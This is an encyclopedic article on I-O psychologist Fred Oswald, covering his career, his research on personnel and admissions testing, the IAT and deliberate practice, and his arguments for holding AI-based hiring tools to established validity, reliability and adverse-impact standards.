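# Fred Oswald: personnel selection psychologist and member of the US National AI Advisory Committee

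## Training, academic posts and professional leadership

Frederick L. (Fred) Oswald is an American psychologist who studies how employers and colleges test people and choose among them. His field is industrial-organizational (I-O) psychology, the study of people at work. He is a professor in the School of Education at the University of California, Irvine, and before that spent about 17 years at Rice University in Houston. From 2022 to 2025 he sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president on AI.

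Oswald's expertise in employment tests is relevant to the committee because some employers now use machine learning software to score applicants from their written answers, recorded interviews or play in a computer game. This software serves as a test, and psychologists had methods for telling good hiring tests from bad ones long before it arrived. In an interview with the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Oswald argued that the federal government had come to see I-O psychologists' expertise as essential to the fair and effective use of AI-based hiring tests. He credited a January 2023 report on such tests, which he had helped to write, and the society's contacts with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. As a former SIOP president speaking to his own profession, he was not a disinterested source,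 but his seat on the committee is consistent with his view.

### From Minnesota to Irvine

Oswald came to the field through an undergraduate course at the University of Texas at Austin on individual differences, the branch of psychology that measures how people vary in ability, personality and interests. The professor who taught it then taught him I-O psychology. He earned a bachelor's degree at Texas in 1992, then a master's (1998) and a doctorate (1999) at the University of Minnesota. By the university's own count, roughly a tenth of SIOP's leaders have studied or taught there.

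Oswald held posts at Purdue University and Michigan State University before joining Rice University in 2008. Rice's faculty list for 2024–25 includes him as Herbert S. Autrey Professor of Psychological Sciences and Professor of Management. His main department was psychology, and he had a courtesy appointment in organizational behavior at Rice's business school. He already held the Autrey Chair, an endowed post in the social sciences, when he became chair of a National Academies board on how people and technology work together, the Association for Psychological Science reported at the time.

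Oswald moved to Irvine in January 2026, and many web pages about him are out of date. One SIOP biography still calls him a Rice professor and the "incoming" editor of a journal he now edits, so it dates from 2025 or earlier. The newer SIOP biography lists him at Irvine and describes his work on the transition from school to work, the knowledge, personality traits and interests that affect how students and employees perform, and the use of AI in schools and workplaces.

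### How psychologists build and judge a hiring test

In autumn 2017 Oswald presented an award to CVS Health for streamlining hiring at a pharmacy call center that took nearly 30 million calls a year. He reported in *The President's Message*, his column for SIOP members, that hold times, transfers and callbacks fell afterwards.

The psychologist begins with a job analysis, a systematic study of the job's tasks and what a person needs to do them. At a workshop that the National Academies published as *Personnel Selection in the Pattern Evidence Domain of Forensic Science* (2017), one speaker explained that the analysis also covers the physical and social setting of the work. The I-O psychologist Nancy Tippins told the same workshop that this step has to come before anyone develops a test. The analysis produces a list of the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs) that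 the job requires. For the call center, these might be knowledge of insurance terms, skill at typing while listening, the ability to follow a procedure with many steps, and conscientiousness.

If the analysis shows that careful, dependable work matters most, the psychologist wants the test to measure conscientiousness. The characteristic a test is meant to measure is called a construct. Nobody can observe conscientiousness directly, so the psychologist has to show that scores on a 40-item questionnaire reflect it rather than, say, reading speed or skill at guessing what the employer wants to hear.

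Reliability is the consistency of scores across conditions that shouldn't affect them. An applicant who takes the questionnaire on Monday and an equivalent version on Thursday should get about the same score, and two interviewers who rate the same answer should roughly agree. *04 Terms to Remember*, a textbook glossary from Texas Wesleyan University, calls this agreement inter-rater reliability. A test can be perfectly reliable and still useless for assessing applicants, as a measurement of shoe size would be.

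Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of test scores. A test can be valid for one use but not another, so a questionnaire that works well for choosing call-center staff may be useless for choosing their managers. One common kind of evidence is the correlation between test scores and a criterion, the outcome the employer wants to predict, such as supervisors' ratings of performance after six months. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't predict the ratings at all, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. With a correlation of 0.30, applicants who score one standard deviation above the average on the test will, on average, be rated 0.30 standard deviations above the average. The prediction for any single applicant can still be far off, but the gain from using the test adds up over hundreds of hires.

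Reliability limits this correlation. In classical test theory, where errors of measurement are random, the observed correlation between a test and a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

r(test, criterion) ≤ √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81 and the supervisors' ratings only 0.49, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63. A weak correlation may therefore reflect careless supervisors as much as a poor test.

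A test that predicts performance can still have adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group, such as women or members of a racial minority, than for another. The usual measure, according to Texas Wesleyan University's *05 Terms to Remember*, is the 80% or four-fifths rule. For example, a company might hire 80 of 200 male applicants and 42 of 150 female applicants for its call center.

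- Selection rate for men: 80 / 200 = 40%
- Selection rate for women: 42 / 150 = 28%
- Ratio of the lower rate to the higher: 28 / 40 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the result counts as a sign of adverse impact. Four-fifths of the men's rate is 32%, so the company would have had to hire 48 women to reach that rate. The rule is crude with small numbers. If ten men and ten women apply and the company hires five men and three women, the ratio is 0.60, and hiring one more woman raises it to 0.80. Analysts therefore usually test for statistical significance as well. The calculation uses only the numbers of applicants and hires in each group, so it works just as well when the scores come from an algorithm that nobody can fully explain.

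### The Uniform Guidelines, the Standards and the Principles

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The *Handbook of Workplace Assessment* lists their issuers as the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice. The Guidelines set out how these agencies would judge hiring procedures under federal discrimination law, but they are not a statute. The agencies expected an employer whose test had adverse impact to produce evidence of its validity, so failing the four-fifths check opens an inquiry but does not by itself prove discrimination. This expectation is also why a psychologist's validity study can end up in court.

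Professional associations publish the other two documents. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly issue the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. The Standards cover testing in schools, clinics and workplaces, and are legally binding only if a legislature, an agency or a contract adopts them.

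SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), now in its fifth edition, applies the same thinking to hiring. A committee spent three years bringing it into line with the 2014 Standards, took comments from SIOP and the APA, and commissioned a legal review. The Principles recognize several kinds of evidence for validity, including the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings, the match between the test's content and the work, the way the items relate to one another, and how applicants go about answering them.

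Oswald was one of the 11 members of that committee, which Tippins chaired with Paul Sackett of the University of Minnesota, according to the document's front matter. The Principles are official SIOP policy, and the APA's Council of Representatives approved them as APA policy too in August 2018. They are not law, but courts have cited them as a source of technical information and deferred to them in employment cases, according to a California State Personnel Board manual on selecting public employees. The manual was describing the 1987 edition, and each court decides how much weight to give such a document. Still, an employer who ignores the Principles is easier for the other side's expert witness to criticize.

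### President of SIOP and chair of APA committees

Before becoming president of SIOP, Oswald chaired its Scientific Affairs Committee from 2012 to 2014 and served on its Executive Board as Research and Science Officer from 2014 to 2016. He was president in 2017–18, after Morton McPhail and before Talya Bauer. The presidency is the middle year of a three-year term, and Bauer told SIOP members that the president elect, president and past president decide much of the society's business together. SIOP is also Division 14 of the APA, so Oswald has led an APA division but has not been president of the APA itself.

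Oswald gave his year as SIOP president the theme "Team SIOP". In *The President's Message* for September, Oswald (2017) described a task force led by the psychologist Steven Rogelberg on how to make I-O research more reliable. Its report dealt with open science, which means making data, materials and research plans available for others to check. Oswald suggested adding "open practice", since many consultants were already giving away their tools and advice online. By the end of the year, the society had rewritten its guidelines for reviewing conference submissions as part of the same effort. By September, a new mentoring program run by the society's Committee for Ethnic and Minority Affairs had signed up more than 70 graduate students and over 130 members willing to advise them.

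The society's lobbying was more relevant to his later work in Washington. SIOP's Government Relations Advocacy Team sorted the profession's expertise into five areas that mattered to federal agencies whichever party held power. They included veterans' affairs, workplace health and safety, and the "technology-enabled workforce", under which Oswald listed members' research on big data. During his presidency, the Executive Board made the team a permanent committee, along with several others. A later SIOP task force on veterans' employment built partly on work from his year.

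Oswald wrote these columns as president for SIOP's own members. They are cheerful, as such reports usually are, and credit nearly every project to the committee that ran it, so they are better evidence of what SIOP did under him than of what he did himself. He was frank about one worry, the direction of the profession. Master's programs were training growing numbers of practitioners, while doctoral programs in organizational behavior produced academics almost exclusively. I-O doctoral programs trained both, and he could not predict what the profession would become. The Principles were only partly the work of his presidency, since the revision had begun well before it and the APA approved them a few months after it ended. OSAE, an association for people who manage such societies, reported that he later helped lead the search that resulted in a new SIOP executive director in 2020.

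Within the APA he chaired the Committee on Psychological Tests and Assessment in 2018, the Open Science and Methodology Committee in 2021 and the Board of Scientific Affairs in 2022. Since 2021 he has also represented the APA on the management committee for the next revision of the Standards. For the 2014 edition, that committee oversaw the project while a separate joint committee wrote the text, so his influence on the new wording is probably indirect. His role still matters for AI in hiring, because the 2014 edition came out before employers had tools that score applicants with large language models, and the profession can use the revision to decide what evidence such tools need.

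### Journal editing

From 2020 to 2025 Oswald was an associate editor of the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, one of the main journals for research on hiring tests. In 2026 he became editor in chief of *Psychological Methods*, the APA's journal for new ways of collecting and analyzing psychological data. In Rice's announcement, *Rice's Fred Oswald named incoming editor for Psychological Methods journal*, he called methods "a process, not just a procedure or an outcome" and named AI, machine learning and open science as areas of opportunity. According to his *Inaugural editorial* (2026), he and his associate editors want to advance qualitative as well as quantitative methods, and combinations of the two, with the help of technologies such as generative AI.

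Some of the journal's contributors want a more specific reform. In August 2025 a group of researchers started a petition, *Adopt Registered Reports at Psychological Methods*, addressed to Oswald and the editorial board. Reviewers of a registered report judge the research question and plan before the results exist. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors keep to the plan. APA's *Registered Reports*, a guide for editors, presents the format as a remedy for selective reporting and the bias toward publishing striking results.

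Papers on methods have their own version of that bias. A researcher who invents a statistical technique usually tests it against older ones on simulated data, and can pick weak rivals or favorable conditions without quite meaning to. One paper then finds method A better than method B, and the next finds the reverse. The petitioners argue that if reviewers approved the comparison in advance, authors would have a reason to propose the strongest rivals and the widest range of conditions, and wouldn't have to repeat long simulations because a reviewer wanted a different setup. They cite encouraging studies in which registered reports scored higher on rigor, but this benefit may not carry over to simulation work, because a simulation is often easy enough to try out privately before submitting a plan, while a large experiment on people seldom is.

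The petition listed at least 22 APA journals that already accepted registered reports. It had 86 signatures and still listed Oswald and the board as not having responded. He has supported open science in general as SIOP president, in his APA committee work and in the editorial, whose abstract includes a commitment to continue and extend the journal's open science practices but does not mention registered reports.

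## Research on tests and measurement before AI

From about 2000 to 2019, Oswald's empirical research dealt mostly with questionnaires, entrance tests and reaction-time tasks. Four of his projects covered college admissions, a short personality test, a test of unconscious bias, and the role of practice in expert performance. In each, Oswald and his co-authors wanted to know what a score measures, how well it predicts what people do, and whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

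### Predicting who will do well at college

At Michigan State University, Oswald worked with the psychologist Neal Schmitt on how to choose among applicants, a problem that colleges share with employers. American colleges rely largely on high school grades and scores on the SAT or ACT, the two national entrance tests. These predict college grades well, but colleges say they also want to produce leaders, good citizens and curious people. The College Board, which owns the SAT, paid the team to develop tests of such qualities.

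The team began with a job analysis of being a student. They took mission statements and educational objectives from the websites of 23 colleges and divided them into 174 fragments (Schmitt, Billington and colleagues, 2011, *Development and Validation of Measures of Noncognitive College Student Potential*). Three researchers sorted the fragments separately and then agreed on 12 dimensions of student performance, including knowledge, leadership, perseverance, ethics and health.

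They built two tests around these dimensions. The first was a biodata questionnaire, a set of multiple-choice questions about a person's past experience and habits. The second was a situational judgment test, in which a student reads about a problem that might come up at college and picks the responses they would be most and least likely to make. The score depends on how well these choices match the judgment of students who have completed two or more years of college. In the first paper, *Developing a biodata measure and situational judgment inventory*, Oswald, Schmitt and colleagues (2004) reported that the two tests improved predictions of student performance beyond those based on entrance-test scores and a standard personality measure.

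The main study, *Prediction of Four-Year College Student Performance using Cognitive and Noncognitive Predictors* (Schmitt, Billington and colleagues, 2009), followed 2,771 students who entered ten colleges in 2004. The researchers gave them 112 biodata questions and 36 situations in their first weeks and collected outcomes about four years later. They reported how much of the variance in an outcome, meaning the differences between students, the predictors explained. For a single predictor, this share is the square of its correlation with the outcome. High school grades and entrance-test scores each correlated 0.53 with college grades, so each alone explained about 28% of the variance. The two overlap, so together they explained 40%.

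| Outcome | Explained by high school grades and entrance tests | Added by biodata and situational judgment |
|---|---|---|
| College grades over four years | 39.8% | 2.9% |
| Self-rated performance on the 12 dimensions | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Citizenship, such as helping classmates | 1.2% | 20.1% |
| Skipping class | 3.3% | 11.6% |

The new tests improved predictions of college grades only slightly. They also added little for graduation, raising the share of students whom the researchers could correctly classify as graduating or not graduating within four years from 62.9% to 65.0%. High school grades and entrance tests were close to useless for predicting the other outcomes, and students with higher entrance-test scores reported skipping slightly more classes.

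The large gains warrant more caution than the small ones because students described their own past on the biodata questionnaire and later rated their own performance. Students who generally thought highly of themselves would tend to do well on both. The gap of almost four years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and Schmitt and colleagues recommended collecting ratings from classmates and teachers. Only 593 of the original students answered the final survey.

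Group differences were much smaller on the new tests. Black students averaged 1.18 standard deviations below white students on the entrance tests but only 0.20 below on the situational judgment test. For Hispanic students the gaps were 0.80 and 0.13. The gaps varied across the biodata scales. Black students scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than white students on health and 0.52 higher on career orientation.

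To estimate the effect on admissions, Schmitt and colleagues ranked the students in two ways. One ranking used only high school grades and entrance tests, and the other gave equal weight to grades, entrance tests and the new tests combined. If a college took the top 15%, Black students would make up 0.9% of those admitted under the first ranking and 4.1% under the second. The Hispanic share would rise from 4.3% to 6.4%, and the admitted group's average college grades would fall by only 0.018 grade points. At a college that admitted 85% of applicants, the choice of ranking would hardly matter.

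Black students made up 19.4% of the pool, so at the selective college the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one would rise only from about 0.04 to about 0.19, still far below the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires. The study also had little evidence on the grades of the Black students such a college would admit. Two colleges that had enrolled many Black and Hispanic students dropped out, and the researchers had college grades for only one Black student in the top 15% under the second ranking and for none under the first.

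Adding a test with a small group difference can even make the overall gap wider, as Schmitt and colleagues warned. If a college standardizes two scores and adds them with equal weight, the gap on the total is:

gap on total = (gap on test 1 + gap on test 2) / √(2 + 2r)

Here r is the correlation between the tests. With gaps of 0.6 and 0.4 and no correlation, the gap on the total is 1.0 / √2 = 0.71. This is larger than either gap because unrelated errors and strengths partly cancel out when the college adds the scores, while the group differences add up. In the admissions study, the entrance-test gap was so large and the situational judgment gap so small that the total had a smaller gap than the entrance test alone. With a correlation of about 0.20, the gap on the total would be (1.18 + 0.20) / √2.4 = 0.89.

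The most serious obstacle to using the tests was faking. The students in the main study already had their places, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. When the team gave the tests to applicants, most average scores were 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than enrolled students', even though the applicants knew their answers wouldn't affect admission. Ten minutes of coaching raised scores by about half a standard deviation. Schmitt and colleagues reported in 2011 that applicants' scores still predicted outcomes nearly as well, but nobody had yet tried the tests where admission depended on them. The 2009 paper suggested that faking and coaching might be a major reason the College Board had not promoted such tests for admissions.

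In *The use of background and ability profiles to predict college student outcomes*, Schmitt, Oswald and colleagues (2007) used their data to sort students with similar profiles across 14 variables into five groups. The groups differed in grades, absence and satisfaction with college, but knowing a student's group did not improve predictions based on a weighted sum of the same 14 variables.

### The Mini-IPIP and the cost of a shorter test

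The admissions tests had 148 questions between them, far more than most surveys have room for when measuring personality. Donnellan, Oswald and colleagues (2006) made a much shorter personality test in *The Mini-IPIP scales*, cutting a 50-item questionnaire to 20 items, four for each of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism, and intellect or imagination. They took the items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a collection of several thousand questionnaire items.

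Across five studies, the short scales had reliabilities of at least 0.60, as estimated by coefficient alpha, which reflects how consistently people answer the items on a scale. When people retook the test weeks or months later, their scores were about as stable as those from the long version.

A shorter scale is usually less reliable because every answer partly reflects chance, such as a misread word or a bad morning, and these accidents cancel out better over ten items than over four. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected reliability of a scale that is k times as long, where r is the reliability of the original:

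new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The four-item Mini-IPIP scales have an average reliability of 0.70, according to the International Personality Item Pool's *Characteristics of the Mini-IPIP Shortened Measures of the Big-Five Domains*. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a scale 2.5 times as long, with ten equally good items, would have a reliability of 0.85.

This loss is tolerable in research on large groups. If conscientiousness had a true correlation of 0.30 with a perfectly measured outcome, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.28 with the ten-item scale and 0.25 with the four-item scale. A survey of several thousand people would be large enough to detect either.

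The loss of reliability matters more when judging one job applicant. The typical error in a person's score is √(1 − reliability) standard deviations, which grows from 0.38 to 0.55 when the scale is shortened. The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±0.75 standard deviations on the long scale and ±1.07 on the short one, enough to make an average applicant look outstanding.

Shortening a test can also change what it measures. The short scales correlate between 0.85 and 0.93 with the long ones, but these correlations are inflated because each short scale shares its four items with the long version. The IPIP therefore also reports how each short scale correlates with the six items that the researchers left out. For extraversion, the correlation is 0.78, about as high as the reliability of the two sets of items allows. For intellect, it is 0.56, although reliability would allow about 0.69,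 so the short intellect scale probably lost some of the content of the long one.

The IPIP project also objects to the test's name and labels. "IPIP" refers to the whole pool of items, not one questionnaire. The parent scales come from research on the words people use to describe personality, not from the related Five-Factor Model that Donnellan and colleagues referred to. They also reversed the scoring of the emotional stability scale and called it neuroticism, though most psychologists regard the two as opposite ends of nearly the same trait.

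Other researchers have since tested the Mini-IPIP on very different groups. *Psychometric Properties of the Mini-IPIP in a Large, Nationally Representative Sample* (Baldasaro, Shanahan and Bauer, 2013) found the expected five traits and acceptable reliability on most scales among 15,701 young American adults. *Psychometric Properties of the Arabic Version of the Mini-IPIP Five-Factor Personality Scale* (Alansari, 2025) reported reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.82 among students in Kuwait. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* lists much lower average reliabilities in a Ukrainian sample (0.61) and a Malaysian one (0.56). Anyone who wants to use the test in a new language or country therefore needs to check its reliability there before using it.

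### Does the Implicit Association Test predict discrimination?

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a computer task designed to detect attitudes people may not admit to or know about. In the race version, a person sorts faces and words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Someone who is faster in the first of these rounds gets a score that the test's supporters interpret as an automatic preference for white people. Many psychologists also expected the score to predict how people treat members of other races.

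In 2009 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald, who had led the development of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and three colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) later summarized its findings: IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.236 with racially discriminatory behavior, about twice the 0.117 for questionnaires in which people reported their own attitudes.

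In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues did their own meta-analysis and reached a less favorable result. They looked at prejudice against both racial and ethnic groups and separated six kinds of outcome, including behavior toward someone in person, policy preferences and brain activity. The IAT predicted every kind of outcome poorly except brain activity, and did no better than simple questionnaires. Replication Index, a website on the credibility of psychological research, gives their pooled correlation as 0.148, which explains 2.2% of the variance, down from 5.6% in the earlier estimate.

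The two teams had counted partly different things. In a supplement, *Information on Data Problems Encountered in Greenwald, Poehlman, et al. (2009)*, Oswald and colleagues listed what they regarded as errors and omissions in the earlier work. For instance, Greenwald's team had put a study of Germans interacting with German and Turkish partners in a category meant for relations between Black and white people.

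Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied that even small effects can add up to substantial discrimination when they touch many people, or the same people many times. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that half of a company's managers score high on the IAT and half score low, and that half of all their decisions go against a minority candidate. With a correlation of 0.148, the high scorers would decide against the candidate about 57% of the time and the low scorers about 43%. If each group made 10,000 decisions, the high scorers would make roughly 1,480 more decisions against minority candidates than the low scorers.

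But this calculation assumes that correlations from psychology experiments hold in real workplaces. It also assumes that the attitude behind the score causes the decisions. Replication Index objects that a correlation cannot establish this. Oswald and his co-authors replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, whose subtitle calls the effects small and "of unknown societal significance". They argued that every meta-analysis, including their opponents', had found that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly.

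Later evidence has lowered the estimate again. Mahzarin Banaji, who co-wrote the 2015 reply, also worked on a larger meta-analysis by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), and Replication Index gives its correlation as 0.097, or about 1% of the variance. Kurdi and colleagues also found that studies regularly ignored measurement error, which weakens correlations. If the IAT and the measures of behavior each had a reliability of 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.097 would correspond to about 0.19 between the underlying attitude and behavior. The higher correlation would support a psychologist's theory of bias more than it would help an employer screen managers, because the employer has only the error-prone score.

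Oswald's side has been right about the size of the correlation, but its importance for society is still disputed. In their critical review *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps*, Jussim, Careem and colleagues (2019) concluded that the IAT is not a clean measure of unconscious bias but does predict discrimination at least modestly. Researchers can infer little about how common discrimination is from a weak test of individual bias, but they can measure discrimination directly, for example by sending employers matched applications under different names.

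### How much does practice explain?

In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that differences in expert performance come largely from differences in deliberate practice, meaning practice done specifically to improve. Popular books spread the idea. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested it in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), a meta-analysis of 88 studies with more than 11,000 people. In the results as first published, practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and under 1% in professional work.

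These figures are approximate because the three authors published a *Corrigendum* (2018) to the paper. *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020), Progress Focused's summary of a later paper by Ericsson and Kyle Harwell, gives 14% for all fields together.

A strong predictor can sound weak when its strength is reported as variance explained. The 26% for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51, and the 18% for sports to about 0.42. For comparison, situational judgment tests, which employers still find worth using, have an average correlation of about 0.20 with job performance before correction for error. The results contradict the claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between people, but practice is still a strong predictor in games, music and sports.

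Poor records of practice might explain some of the shortfall, since people have to remember how much they practiced years ago. But *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014), which Oswald co-wrote, reported that practice explained only about a third of the variance in chess and music, even after setting aside variance due to unreliable measurement. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) cites a study that found chess players needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to become masters.

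In *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice Versus Identifying Optimal Practice Activities*, Ericsson (2016) objected that the meta-analyses by Macnamara and colleagues had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. He described deliberate practice as individual training on tasks that a teacher has chosen, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. He also complained that their 2016 paper on sports, which Oswald did not co-write, had left out two studies of coach-led individual training with correlations of 0.87 and 0.92. Those figures came from comparing athletes at different competitive levels, a design that can produce much higher correlations than a sample covering the whole range of ability.

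Macnamara and her co-authors replied in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that Ericsson's criticism contained contradictions, omissions and errors. His point about definitions is still fair, because a study that mixes team scrimmages with one-to-one coaching can't show what the coaching alone achieves. But even with a narrower definition, supporting the original claim would require someone to record teacher-designed practice separately, follow learners for years, and find that such practice explains most of the difference between them.

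## The case for holding AI hiring tools to testing standards

By 2021 vendors were selling employers tests that looked nothing like questionnaires. In *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (2021), Tippins, Oswald and McPhail argued that these products were still tests. The Uniform Guidelines cover any procedure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, including a scored video or computer game. The three psychologists therefore wanted the profession to hold the new tools to the same standards as the old ones. They were not neutral, since Tippins and Oswald had helped write the Principles and their proposal gave I-O psychologists a central role.

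### Technologies, data and algorithms

Tippins and colleagues divide a new assessment into three parts. The technology is the format, such as a game or a video interview. The data are what the employer extracts from it, and the algorithm turns the data into a score. A video interview can measure job knowledge, friendliness or nothing useful, just as a paper test can be good or bad, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to call video interviews or games valid in general.

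In 2020, Oswald proposed that the data AI hiring tools use lie on a continuum, from intentional responses, such as an applicant's answer to a question about an angry customer, to incidental data that the applicant barely controls, such as facial movements, tone of voice or the time between mouse clicks. One interview can supply both kinds. In Rice University's *AI technology no silver bullet for hiring the best employees*, Oswald warned that an algorithm might pick up gestures and expressions along with the job knowledge it was supposed to score. He also said that games were engaging but that much more data was needed to support using them in hiring. A later guide for employers, the CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, likewise found too little evidence that games consistently work better than traditional tests.

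Most of these algorithms learn from past cases. The developer has the program find patterns in data on people whose job performance is known, then checks its predictions on people it has not seen, perhaps a random 20% whose data was held back. Tippins and colleagues expected data quality to matter more than the choice of algorithm, because different algorithms often make very similar predictions.

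They also acknowledged the tools' benefits. One employer received 500,000 resumes a year for its sales jobs, and reading each for a minute would have taken over 1,000 working days. Machines can also score interviews more consistently than people, who often score them poorly. But they complained that vendors rarely published the evidence.

### What a random-number generator can do

Vendors often advertised that their tools had little or no adverse impact. Tippins and colleagues replied that a random-number generator, without AI, can also quickly reduce a large pool of applicants with no adverse impact.

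Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 jobs. A random draw gives everyone a 10% chance, so on average it picks 50 men and 50 women, and the ratio of their selection rates is 1. But the people it picks will perform no better, on average, than the people it rejects.

Now suppose the employer hires the 100 top scorers on a test that correlates 0.24 with job performance. If scores follow a normal curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is 0.24 × 1.75 = 0.42 standard deviations above the average applicant's. About 67 of the 100 will come from the better-performing half of the applicants, compared with 50 under the random draw.

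Random selection can fail the four-fifths check by chance. The ratio drops below 0.80 whenever the draw includes 44 or fewer of either sex, which happens about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 applicants and 1,000 jobs, random selection almost never fails. Even with numbers that large, a passing ratio doesn't show whether the tool can find capable workers.

### Is prediction enough?

The paper raises 11 concerns. Three are about the link to the job (the theory behind the predictors, job analysis and job relevance), and four are statistical (methodology, validity, reliability and changes to the system). The other four are applicants' control over their data, their reactions, communication with them, and ethics. Each discussion ends with questions, many of which the authors deliberately left open, such as whether an employer needs to know why a measure predicts performance, as long as it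 does.

Tippins and colleagues imagined an algorithm that finds theology coursework predicts success in sales. Some I-O psychologists would use the finding because, for them, a correlation with an outcome the employer cares about is enough and an explanation is "nice to know". This view has a respectable history. Critics had complained for decades that biodata and situational judgment tests, both of which Oswald helped develop for colleges, lacked a theory. US law does not require a theory either, as long as the test has no adverse impact.

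The best counterexample is a test for managers that gives credit for past leadership experience. The experience may predict performance ratings, but companies may have offered men more chances to lead, and supervisors may also rate men higher. Checking the algorithm on new cases would not expose the problem if the same supervisors had rated those people too. A more accurate algorithm would reproduce their preferences more closely. A job analysis gives the employer an independent reason for choosing both the predictor and the criterion.

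An unexplained pattern can also stop working. Theology graduates might have sold well because a nearby seminary had closed and several unusually capable people needed work. The next group would have no such advantage, and an employer who never asked why the first group sold well would find out only after hiring them.

The prediction-only view is more convincing when the outcome is hard to dispute. Tippins and colleagues accept that an employer may not need a job analysis to justify predicting turnover or theft, which matter in any job. An employer who predicts resignations and checks the predictions every year needs a theory less than one who predicts supervisors' opinions, but would still need to check whether a predictor such as postal code was standing in for race.

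Employers often fall short of this standard with ordinary tests. The authors acknowledge that many skip job analysis, or buy a "sales test" assuming that all sales jobs are alike. Requiring a proper job analysis only of AI vendors would hold them to a higher standard than much of the existing industry meets.

### Too many variables and moving algorithms

While a traditional study might have 30 people for every variable, a machine learning study can have 30 variables for every person. Ordinary regression can't give a single answer in that case, because infinitely many combinations of weights fit the data perfectly.

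Chance correlations also become a serious problem. If a developer tests 3,000 worthless variables on 100 employees, about 150 will show a statistically significant correlation with performance at the usual 5% level. Machine learning methods guard against this by checking predictions on people whose data wasn't used to train the model. The protection weakens if the developer tries many algorithms and reports the one that happened to do best on those people, a practice the authors call suspect.

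*Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought* (Hickman, Liff and colleagues, 2024) challenged the belief that scoring interviews by machine takes thousands of observations, so small samples may be less of an obstacle than psychologists assumed. The study also examined the reliability of the human ratings used to train the program, though a larger sample would not fix ratings that measure the wrong thing.

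Some vendors update their algorithms frequently, sometimes after every test. Updates help if the job or the applicants have changed, but they may also fit the algorithm to chance patterns in the latest data. An applicant who qualifies on Monday might fail on Friday with the same answers. Updates also make it harder to check for adverse impact. If a company changes its algorithm every month, an analyst who combines a year's hires is averaging 12 different tests, while one who analyzes each month separately may have too few hires to detect a problem. Tippins and colleagues noted that each change also calls for new documentation of the tool's validity.

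### Faces, voices and the internet

Applicants have traditionally controlled much of what an employer sees, because they write the resume and choose what to say in the interview. But they cannot easily change the shape of their face or the timbre of their voice, and someone else may have written what appears about them online. Oswald told Rice University that the ability to mine such information did not make it right to do so. He added that algorithms might have too little data on minority or disabled applicants to assess their talents.

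Tippins and colleagues described three possible policies. Employers could use any information that predicts performance, on the grounds that applicants never controlled references or word of mouth either. They could use only information that applicants control, which might also rule out some traditional biodata. Or they could ask for informed consent, as Illinois has required for AI analysis of video interviews since 2020. Consent only modestly protects applicants who need the job and suspect that refusing will count against them.

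The evidence has made it easier to decide against facial analysis. By 2021 one vendor had dropped it because it added too little to prediction. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025), a review generally favorable to AI in hiring, found that analyzing facial features and vocal cues adds little and that few reputable vendors still offer it.

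### SIOP's guidance

The 2021 paper ended with a call for SIOP to explain how the existing Principles apply to AI, without rewriting them. SIOP set up a task force of 11 people, including Oswald. When SIOP announced the group's guidance on AI-based hiring tests in January 2023, the task force's chair, Chris Nye, cited new state and federal laws and growing concern about AI in employment decisions.

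The guidance expanded on a short statement in which SIOP (2022) had set out five criteria for AI-based assessments:

1. Their scores should be fair and unbiased.
2. Their content and scoring should clearly relate to the job.
3. Their scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome.
4. Their scores should be consistent, for example when a person takes the assessment again.
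5. Developers should document every step and decision so that others can check them.

SIOP called these minimal requirements. The second and third together require a tool both to relate to the job and to predict an outcome, which answers the question the 2021 paper left open. But the criteria contain no numbers. Two vendors could both describe their scores as consistent when one had a reliability of 0.60 and the other 0.90, and an employer would need an expert to say whether the difference mattered. A statement published by the EEOC in early 2023 described much of the Principles as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines and applicable to AI.

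### How reliable is an AI score?

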